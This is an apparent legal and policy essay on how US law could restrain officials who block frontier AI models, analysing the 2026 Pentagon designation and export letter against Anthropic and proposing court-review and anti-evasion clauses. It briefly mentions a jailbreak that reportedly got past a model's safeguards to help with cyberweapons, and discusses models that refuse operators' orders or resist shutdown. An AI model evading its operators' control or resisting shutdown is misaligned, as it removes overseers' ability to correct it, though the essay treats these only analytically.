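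The Court struck down the scheme and set out three safeguards. The censor must prove that the law doesn't protect the film. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any restraint before the ruling must also be brief. The court must then decide promptly. The justices reasoned that "the censor's business is to censor", so an official is likely to care less about free expression than a judge does. Ball makes much the same point about an agency created to find dangerous models.

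*Freedman* falls between the two bills. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary block a model for weeks without a court, leaves it to the developer to sue, and sets no deadline for the ruling. The leaked bill puts the burden on the government but doesn't let it block a model before a judge rules, whereas *Freedman* allows a short restraint first. One of Anthropic's June options, a provisional remedy that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it, is close to the *Freedman* rule.

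The Constitution may not require these safeguards for AI models. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. The Supreme Court also held in 2002, in a case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, that the *Freedman* safeguards don't apply to rules that apply regardless of what people say. A rule about a model's ability to design weapons might be one of these. But *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave the government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

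In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because the protections burden the government little when it has good evidence, but make a political order much harder to defend in court. They also make a court less likely to strike down the whole scheme.

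One serious drawback of applying *Freedman* to open weights is that a judge's wrongful release cannot be reversed once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. If a judge wrongly releases a film, the state can sometimes still prosecute the exhibitor, and if a judge wrongly frees a model that runs on its developer's computers, the government can return with better evidence. For open weights, the judge, but not the agency, should be able to extend the restraint briefly.

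### Whether courts are fast and expert enough

American judges can rule within weeks when they treat a case as urgent. In June 1971 the dispute over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, went from the first restraining order against *The New York Times* to a Supreme Court ruling in 15 days. Still, the tariff and Canadian cases took so long that it is reasonable to doubt the courts.

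A closer parallel to AI is a 1979 case in which the government asked a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge blocked the article in March, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that judges will tend to be cautious when a weapon may be involved, which should reassure people who fear that courts would leave a dangerous model available. It is less reassuring for developers, because the article stayed unpublished for about six months without a final ruling.

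Few judges could evaluate a virology test unaided, but they can appoint their own experts, and they regularly decide patent disputes over drugs and computer chips. They also don't need to second-guess every technical judgment. An act could have the judge decide, without deferring to the agency, whether the danger is on the statutory list, whether the agency followed its published method and whether it treated rivals equally. The judge could give more weight to the agency's reading of a test result, as long as the developer could challenge it with its own evidence.

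A workable procedure would combine a fast order with an early hearing:

1. The agency may act only when an independent evaluator, or its own testers using a published method, have found a listed danger. Its senior technical official must sign the finding.
2. The order takes effect at once, and the agency files a case in court the same day.
3. A judge hears both sides within three days. The order lapses after 14 days unless the judge finds that the government will probably prove its case. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, the judge may extend this period once, by another 14 days.
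4. The court gives a full ruling within 60 days of the order. The government must prove the danger, and the judge weighs the harm of blocking the model against the harm of leaving it available.
5. A block lasts no more than 90 days after that ruling. To renew it, the agency must bring current test results back to court.

If the agency can rely on its own testers, a captured evaluator can't prevent it from acting, and the judge can check the published method. The agency should also have to tell the court about any other model that did as well or better on the same test, and the judge should ask why any rival's model that is just as dangerous is still on the market.

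## Preventing the use of other laws to get around the limits

In 2026 the US government twice acted against Anthropic without using an AI law. The Pentagon used laws about buying secure technology to exclude the company from military work, and the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of its models off the market. An AI act with a precise threshold and quick court review would not have prevented either action, because officials could still have used these other laws.

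| Action | Legal authority | Original purpose | Government's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, 3 March | A 2010 defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) and a 2018 law for all agencies (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems | Anthropic might interfere with the military's use of its models |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president's general authority over federal agencies | Direct the work of the executive branch | Strengthen cyber defence without burdening AI companies |
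| Export letter, 12 June | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries | A trick for getting round one model's safeguards could help people build cyberweapons |

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing law.

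On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. His staff wrote the four-page risk memo three days later, and he signed the formal finding on 3 March.

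Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and it has won in one and lost in the other. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the 2010 law (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin read to mean covert acts, not an open contract dispute. She found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

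Hegseth had also skipped the law's safeguards. He had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The regulations required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth instead used one by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. The government plans to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

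The 2018 law is looser. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review its use. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, two of the three judges hearing the case sided with the Pentagon. They reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work when needed.

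The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

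The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect for now, although a judge has struck down its equivalent under the 2010 law. When two statutes overlap, officials can rely on the looser one. Congress could amend both to say that openly refusing a contract term does not, by itself, make a supplier a supply-chain risk.

AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, objects that a company can't become embedded in military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The concern is serious because a commander needs to know what a system will do. But the Pentagon can address it by buying from another company, which Lin's ruling allows, and doesn't need to treat the first one as a saboteur.

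### An order that disclaimed licensing

Executive Order 14409, which set up the NSA's classified benchmark, also lets developers work with the government to choose which "trusted partners" get a model first, according to the Federal Register text. Under Section 3(c), the order imposes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for releasing new models. But ten days after the order, a federal licence requirement took two new models off the market.

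The disclaimer did not prevent this because it only stops officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power. It begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", which doesn't forbid them to use a power they already have, and Commerce had one under export law. Section 5(a) preserves every power that other laws give to agencies. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued for breach of the disclaimer even if it had covered export controls.

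A broader disclaimer would have helped only a little, because the president could revoke it at any time and judges would rarely enforce it. Only a statute can reliably stop one department from requiring a licence that another has promised not to require.

### The export letter of 12 June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

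The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbreak could get past Fable's safeguards and help make a cyberweapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

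Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Commerce's legal basis was weak in several places, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but its letter covered foreigners from every country and did not identify any military intelligence use. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That power fits better, but it still requires an export.

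It is doubtful whether using a chatbot counts as an export. The regulations treat giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code as exporting it to that person's home country. But a chatbot user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that merely having potential access to technology does not count. The department could reply that a rival might copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to millions of questions, a technique called distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

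Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible because some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. That would be a stronger argument for blocking those answers than for blocking every foreigner's homework questions. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

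A legal technology company challenged the letter in court on 23 June. Commerce then eased the controls, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Officials don't need a statute to make a request, so a company has no order to appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

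### What is known about motive

The two courts that examined the Pentagon's actions disagreed about why officials took them. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The same restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

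The Washington majority found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's speech. According to passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it excluded Anthropic only after the company refused the contract term.

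The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. That measure looks more like punishment, and it was the one the government could not defend under any statute.

Less is known about the motive for the June letter, though two facts suggest hostility. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic "forever". *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation only nine days earlier.

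Other facts suggest a real security concern. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which had little reason to invent a flaw because it is a major investor in Anthropic. White House officials had held friendly talks with Anthropic in April about using Mythos to protect important software. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, so its concern was not limited to one company. These facts don't settle the question, since different officials may have had different motives. Comparing what the same kind of attack could get out of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would provide better evidence than social media posts.

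Two courts studied months of emails and public statements and reached opposite conclusions about motive. A protection that works only when a company proves that officials had a bad motive will often fail. It would be safer to restrict what officials may do, whatever their reasons.

### An exclusive-procedure clause

An exclusive-procedure clause makes one statute the only lawful way to do something. An AI act could include this one:

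"No federal official may stop, delay or limit public access to an AI model in the United States because of its capabilities or possible misuse, except under this Act. This section applies despite any other law. A later law creates an exception only if it refers to this section."

The last sentence responds to an earlier failure in surveillance law. In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the ordinary wiretap law the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the court approval the act required. The Justice Department later argued that Congress had implicitly permitted this when it authorised military force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress provided that only a law expressly authorising such surveillance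 could create another exception.

Officials could still evade the clause by giving a different reason for an order. Commerce would probably say that it acted in June because foreigners had access to the models, not because of what the models could do. The clause should therefore count an order as a block if complying with it would foreseeably remove a model from general use in the United States, whatever the order's stated purpose. The act should also forbid officials to penalise other companies for dealing with a developer, which would cover Hegseth's ban on contractors doing so.

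Developers could also exploit the effects test. A company could avoid building any way to identify foreign users, so that every export control would force it to shut down its model for Americans too and would therefore count as a block. The judge should be able to decide whether the developer could reasonably have complied without cutting off everyone else.

The clause should leave several powers alone:

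- choosing which models the government buys for its own use;
- prosecuting crimes;
- imposing sanctions on named foreign people and organisations;
- controlling the transfer of model weights to other countries.

The national-security objection is that nobody can foresee every threat. For example, a model might help a foreign navy track American submarines, a threat that is not on any list of catastrophic risks. If the clause barred officials from using export law, they might be unable to stop the harm while Congress debated. This is the best argument against exclusivity, and the carve-outs answer only part of it. Commerce could still stop the developer from sending the weights abroad or ban the navy's known suppliers from using the model. If that wasn't enough, Commerce would need a fast-track vote in Congress, and some harm might occur before then. If legislators found this risk too great,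 they could allow one 14-day emergency order for an unlisted foreign military threat, with a judge reviewing the evidence in private.

A president might also claim a constitutional power that no statute can remove. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to keep production going during the Korean War. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. An exclusive-procedure clause would put Congress's will on record, but it could not guarantee that a court would rule against the president, because judges often defer to the government in wartime. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed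 a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict.

### Published reasons and equal treatment

The public learned what the June letter said because Bloomberg published it four days later. An act could require the official who restricts a model to sign a statement before the order takes effect and publish it within two days. Like the blocking orders proposed earlier, the statement would name the danger and the test result. It would also cite the legal authority for the order and list each milder measure the official had considered.

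The 2010 procurement law already required written reasons, but Hegseth wrote only that less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available" and sent six identical letters to congressional committees that did not discuss any such measures. An act should therefore make an order invalid if its statement of reasons only repeats the words of the statute. Requiring the statement first would also prevent officials from announcing a decision and writing the evidence for it days later.

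Security officials would object that published reasons can help attackers. If Commerce had described the jailbreak in June, people could have tried it on other models. The act should let officials give the technique and the detailed results only to the judge, while publishing the type of danger and the legal authority. Judges should be sceptical of secrecy claims. In the California case the government filed its entire record publicly, so concern about secrets can't explain why it gave Anthropic no warning.

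Equal treatment would address Anthropic's complaint that rival models had the same flaw. The court procedure proposed earlier already makes the agency report comparable models, and the act could extend that duty to restrictions under any law:

Within 14 days of restricting a model, the official must tell the court how other publicly available models perform on the same test and justify any difference in treatment.

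The comparison should include each model's safeguards, because two equally capable models can differ greatly in how easily people can misuse them. An official with a good reason could still treat comparable models differently, for example if foreign spies had infiltrated only one of the developers.

The rule lets officials act first and compare afterwards, to meet the objection that the government should not have to leave a dangerous model available while it tests six others. But an official could satisfy the rule by blocking the other six too, which would be much worse for users. The judge should therefore ask whether each block is necessary as well as whether the official treated the companies alike.

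### Limits on individual licence letters

A letter is well suited to targeting one company because Commerce can write it in private without restricting anyone else, and the recipient has few ways to fight it. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute that lets people challenge arbitrary agency action. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials exceeded their legal authority.

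Congress could keep these letters for AI but limit them:

1. The letter must name the foreign country, organisation or person that concerns Commerce, and the use it wants to prevent. "All foreign nationals" is not specific enough.
2. It must match the regulation it cites. A rule about military intelligence users can't support a ban on tourists and graduate students.
3. It lapses after 60 days unless Commerce proposes a public rule that applies to every similar model.
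4. If it would remove a model from general use in the United States, Commerce must use the AI act's own procedure instead.

These limits would have stopped the letter of 12 June as written, but Commerce could still have ordered Anthropic to block particular foreign users. Congress should also decide whether remote use of a model is an export. Passing the House's bill without these limits would give Commerce a much stronger legal basis for a similar letter.

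Commerce would object that the letters are useful because they are fast and secret. If it announced a chip rule a month in advance, Chinese buyers could spend that month stockpiling. The objection is convincing for chips but much less so for a chatbot with millions of users, who would notice within hours if it disappeared. A secret letter might still be useful for cutting off one foreign customer without alerting it, and the first limit allows that. The 60-day deadline is harder to defend, because a public rule might reveal which abilities worry the government. A judge could extend the deadline if Commerce showed that publication would cause specific harm.

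### Informal threats and *NRA v. Vullo*

All these limits apply to formal orders, so officials could avoid them by pressuring companies informally. The main constitutional protection against this comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance and banking in New York, urged companies to reconsider their ties to the NRA, the gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups.

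The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress its views. To tell a threat from persuasion, courts look at the official's power over the recipient, the wording and tone of the message, any mention of consequences, and how the recipient understood the message.

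In the Anthropic case, the government argued that a dispute about contract terms involves no speech. Lin, relying on *Vullo*, replied that officials can violate a group's right to free speech by attacking its business relationships.

The case would protect AI developers only in some situations. If an official threatened a company's export licence because its chatbot had criticised the president, the company would have a strong claim. But if the official said that a model was too good at hacking and asked the company to delay it, the request would not be about anyone's views, even if the company complied out of fear. A company that sues may also fail to win damages. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

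An AI act could fill these gaps with a rule that doesn't depend on speech:

"No official may threaten to use, or offer to withhold, any government power in order to make a developer delay, withdraw or change a model, except by an order under this Act. Any request to do so must be in writing and state that the developer may refuse."

The agency would publish each request within 30 days. The public log proposed earlier, which covers requests about what a model may say, would then also cover requests about when a company may release it. Developers could ask a court for an injunction and a fixed payment from the agency itself, so an official's personal immunity would not block the claim.

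OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 shows why the written statement is worth having. The company may have agreed because it shared the government's concern or feared the consequences of refusing. A written request would show whether the government had mentioned consequences, though not why OpenAI agreed. After the June shutdown, some developers might not believe they were free to refuse, however the request was worded.

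Security agencies would object that they need to warn companies quickly and quietly. If the NSA learned on a Saturday night that foreign hackers had broken into a developer's servers, its staff should be able to warn the developer without waiting for a lawyer to approve a letter. The rule should exempt warnings that share information without asking the developer to restrict its model. In an emergency, an official could request a restriction by phone and put it in writing within a day, and a judge could delay publication of the request while an attack was still under way.

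The Pentagon would add that bargaining always involves consequences, since any buyer can threaten to go elsewhere. The act should let the government say it won't buy a model without certain terms, but it should not let officials threaten a company's other customers or threaten to use an emergency law to make the company supply the model, because no ordinary buyer could do either.

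## Testing a draft against a hostile officeholder

Drafters who trust the current government can easily miss what a later one could do with the same words. To find out, they can imagine that the power has passed to an official who wants to misuse it, write the order that official would issue, and look for the first provision that would block the order.

### Patel's objection and the replies

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ran an informal version of this test on 11 March 2026, eight days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), he argued that terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that they would give a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". An official could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are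 misguided, or an autonomy risk for being trained to refuse orders it considers wrong, such as orders to help with mass surveillance or with prosecuting the president's enemies.

The refusal example is the more worrying because safety researchers do fear models that resist human control. Patel wants models to have a firm moral sense, since people who refused orders have sometimes prevented disasters. East German border guards, for example, did not shoot the crowds crossing the Berlin Wall in 1989. A loosely written statute might not distinguish that kind of refusal from a model escaping its operators.

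Critics called people hypocrites for having called for AI regulation and then siding with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Wiblin (2026), another podcast host, replied that someone can support letting a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes. He is right that this isn't hypocrisy. But Patel worries that corrupt fire chiefs are to be expected, and the analogy doesn't show that a law can restrain one.

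The definitions in recent laws and bills address part of that worry. Of Patel's terms, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use only "catastrophic risk" as a trigger, and both define it with a minimum level of harm and a closed list of mechanisms. The tariff example falls outside the definition because criticising a policy is not on the list. The refusal example comes closer to meeting it, because the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lists a model "evading control of such developer or a user", and a federal agency that buys access to a model is a user.

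Having no AI law would not be safe either. In *Locked Down*, Leicht invites readers to spend an afternoon reading the export regulations and the Defense Production Act and working out how quickly a president could use them to turn a private AI company into a quasi-governmental body. He supports passing the FRONTIER Act soon, partly to contain this improvised use of existing law. Patel also pointed out that the Pentagon was already using statutes unrelated to AI. A new law therefore reduces the danger only if it restricts some of the powers officials already have.

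Patel would rather ban destructive uses, such as launching cyberattacks, and restrict how the government may use AI. This would give officials no power over the models, but the police could act only once somebody had started planning an attack, which may be too late for an engineered virus. He admits he doesn't know how to design a safe regulator, and that common rules could help careful companies that would otherwise fall behind careless ones. His argument is a good reason to test each draft, though it doesn't show that every draft will fail.

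### How to run the test

1. Choose the official who would hold the power. Assume a political motive, a loyal staff and a deadline such as an election.
2. Write the whole order, including the risk it cites, the evidence and the remedy. This shows which words in the act the official would rely on.
3. Find the first provision that stops the order. A provision counts only if someone the official can't dismiss can enforce it before the order has achieved its purpose.
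4. Delete that provision and try again, to see whether the act has a second barrier.
5. Let the official seek the same result under other laws.

The drafter shouldn't write the orders, because people tend to go easy on their own work. Lawyers who work for the opposing party would be a better choice.

### Three orders under three regimes

Each of these invented orders comes from an official who wants to help the president.

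- **Surveillance:** A model refuses to match faces in protest footage to names for a federal police agency. The official suspends it for evading its user's control, arguing that the agency could miss a plot to kill more than 50 people.
- **Election:** Five weeks before a vote, a chatbot tells users that the president's claims of fraud are unsupported. The official restricts it, citing its hacking skills, until the developer adds "safeguards" that include a filter on election answers.
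- **Critic:** Two models get the same worrying score on a virus test. The official holds back the one whose developer has criticised the president and lets the other go on sale.

The table shows the first provision that would stop each order if Congress adopted all the safeguards in Anthropic's June framework, including court enforcement.

| Order | Disclosure law like SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
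|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No power to block | None for up to 45 days, then court review | Limit to four listed violations |
| Election | No power to block | None for up to 45 days, then court review | Limit to four listed violations |
| Critic | No power to block | No equal-treatment clause; a court could later call the difference arbitrary | Equal-treatment rule, which a court enforces |

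The disclosure law passes the test because it gives officials little to abuse. An official could still sue a critic over faulty paperwork while ignoring the same faults in a rival's. Penalties run up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). A state disclosure law also can't stop a federal official from using export controls.

The FRONTIER Act fails all three tests, mainly because of timing. The Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order after only a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment, and the order can stay in force through a five-week campaign before a court reviews it. In the election case, the developer would probably win in court eventually, since a filter on election answers does nothing about hacking. But the developer might well add the filter anyway to avoid losing five weeks of business.

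The bill does better on the last step of the test. Under Section 8(l), the executive branch, including the president, can restrict a frontier model as an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. Restrictions that ignore the procedure are unenforceable, and the developer can sue. Anthropic could have used this clause against the June export letter, because the government said it feared a cyberweapon. But an official could avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as foreign access or a model's unreliability in military work. The exclusive-procedure clause proposed earlier would be harder to avoid because it applies whatever reason the official gives.

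Anthropic's framework stops all three orders on the first attempt but is weaker against the second. The official could allege that the critic violated the rules on evaluators and ask a court to bar the critic's next model. The framework gives the judge some standards for access, since an evaluator should receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. But the official could still argue that some answers were unreasonable or that the evaluator had too little time.

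An official may be able to delay a release without issuing an order. Leicht expects agencies that see models before release to "slow-roll the evals" and let the launch slip. Anthropic suggests that government testing could eventually replace private evaluators. If a release then depended on the government's test, an official could delay a critic's model by not finishing the test. An act could prevent this by letting the developer use a licensed private evaluator if the government hasn't finished within 30 days.

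The FRONTIER Act would need three changes to pass this test. It should guarantee a court hearing within days and require the Secretary to justify treating equally dangerous models differently. It should also say something like "A model does not evade control by refusing an instruction, unless the instruction is to monitor, correct or stop the model." Under the exception, a model that resists being shut down could still count as evading control.

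### The opposite test

A draft can stop every abusive order by making all orders slow, so it also needs a test with a dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model already on sale can guide novices through making a pandemic virus, and the developer contests every step in court. The table below counts days from that finding, assuming that officials need one day to issue an order or file a case and that a judge's first ruling takes between 14 and 90 days. Anthropic's framework sets no deadline for evaluators to warn the government, so the table uses the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours.

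| Regime | Days until the model comes down |
|---|---|
| Disclosure law like SB 53 | No limit, because nobody can order it |
| FRONTIER Act | 4 |
| Anthropic's framework, with provisional remedies | 4 |
| Anthropic's framework, with fast-tracked lawsuits only | 18 to 94 |
| Anthropic's leaked October bill | 18 to 94 |
| Immediate order with a hearing within three days, as proposed earlier | 4 |

The disclosure law fails because it doesn't let the state remove a model after a frightening test result. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death. But a test result may not count as an incident, so the state might not even hear about it in time.

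The leaked bill also gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind it lists, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim argues that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. That is plausible if the bill made a lawsuit the government's only option, since the June export letter took two models off the market within hours.

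These delays could be deadly. If each day on sale carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 20,000 people, the expected toll is two deaths a day. A block on day 94 would then mean 180 more expected deaths than a block on day 4. This is a strong reason to let the order take effect first and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act also deals well with a developer that keeps resisting the order. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the order, and the Secretary can quickly reject repeat requests to lift it that contain no new information. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer can't sell the same system under another name. However, a hostile official could use that rule to block most of a critic's future products with one order.

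All these counts assume that the official wants to act. If the dangerous model belonged to a friend of the president, the evaluator would have to warn the Secretary, who could choose to do nothing. State attorneys general can ask to receive evaluators' reports, but they can't suspend a model. An official could also leave the regulator weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill provides for the office that would run the scheme. Congress could require evaluators to send the same warning to the opposition's senior committee members, and require the Secretary to explain any refusal to act within three days.

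### Signs of drift to publish each year

These tests can only catch abuses that somebody imagines in advance. Once the act is in force, an outside auditor should publish figures that would reveal others:

- the share of tests, requests and orders that concern something outside the original list of risks;
- for models with equal test results, how often the office restricted each developer's models and how long it took to test them;
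- the number of provisional orders that lapsed before a court could review them, and how many were in force during the two months before a federal election;
- the number of orders that the office's technical staff had advised against;
- the number of evaluators that lost their licences within a year of clearing a model.

The FRONTIER Act requires some reports that could include these figures. Twice a year, the Secretary must tell four congressional committees about every order, every hearing's outcome and any change to the published testing methods. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish this report. Congress's audit office must also report each year on whether evaluators are independent of the AI industry. The office should also examine whether they are independent of the government.

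Suppose the testing office takes 50 actions in its first year and 80 in its fourth. Two of the first-year actions and 20 of the fourth-year actions fall outside the risks Congress assigned it. The share of outside actions has risen from 4% to 25%, and they account for 18 of the 30 added actions, so most of the office's growth has come from work Congress didn't give it.

Now suppose that 24 models get equally worrying test results over three years and the office restricts eight of them. Critics of the president made eight of the 24 models, and the office restricted five of those (62.5%). It restricted only three of the other 16 (about 19%). If the office had chosen its eight at random, the chance of restricting five or more of the critics' models would be:

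(56 × 560 + 28 × 120 + 8 × 16 + 1) ÷ 735,471 ≈ 0.047

The bottom number is how many ways there are to choose eight models from 24, and the top number is how many of those include at least five of the critics' models. A result at least this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 21 times. That justifies demanding an explanation but doesn't prove bias, since the critics' models might have had weaker safeguards.

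The office should publish its results by developer and leave outsiders to decide who counts as a critic, because a hostile officeholder could use an official list of critics to target them. But an outsider who sorts the companies in ten unrelated ways has up to a 40% chance of finding, by luck alone, at least one gap that a single comparison would show only 5% of the time. The auditor should therefore choose the main comparisons before seeing the results.

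The figures should also trigger a response. Delayed-notice search warrants multiplied for years while official reports showed that hardly any concerned terrorism. An act could require public hearings whenever more than 10% of the office's work falls outside its original subjects, and end the office's authority over the new subjects six months later unless Congress votes to add them.
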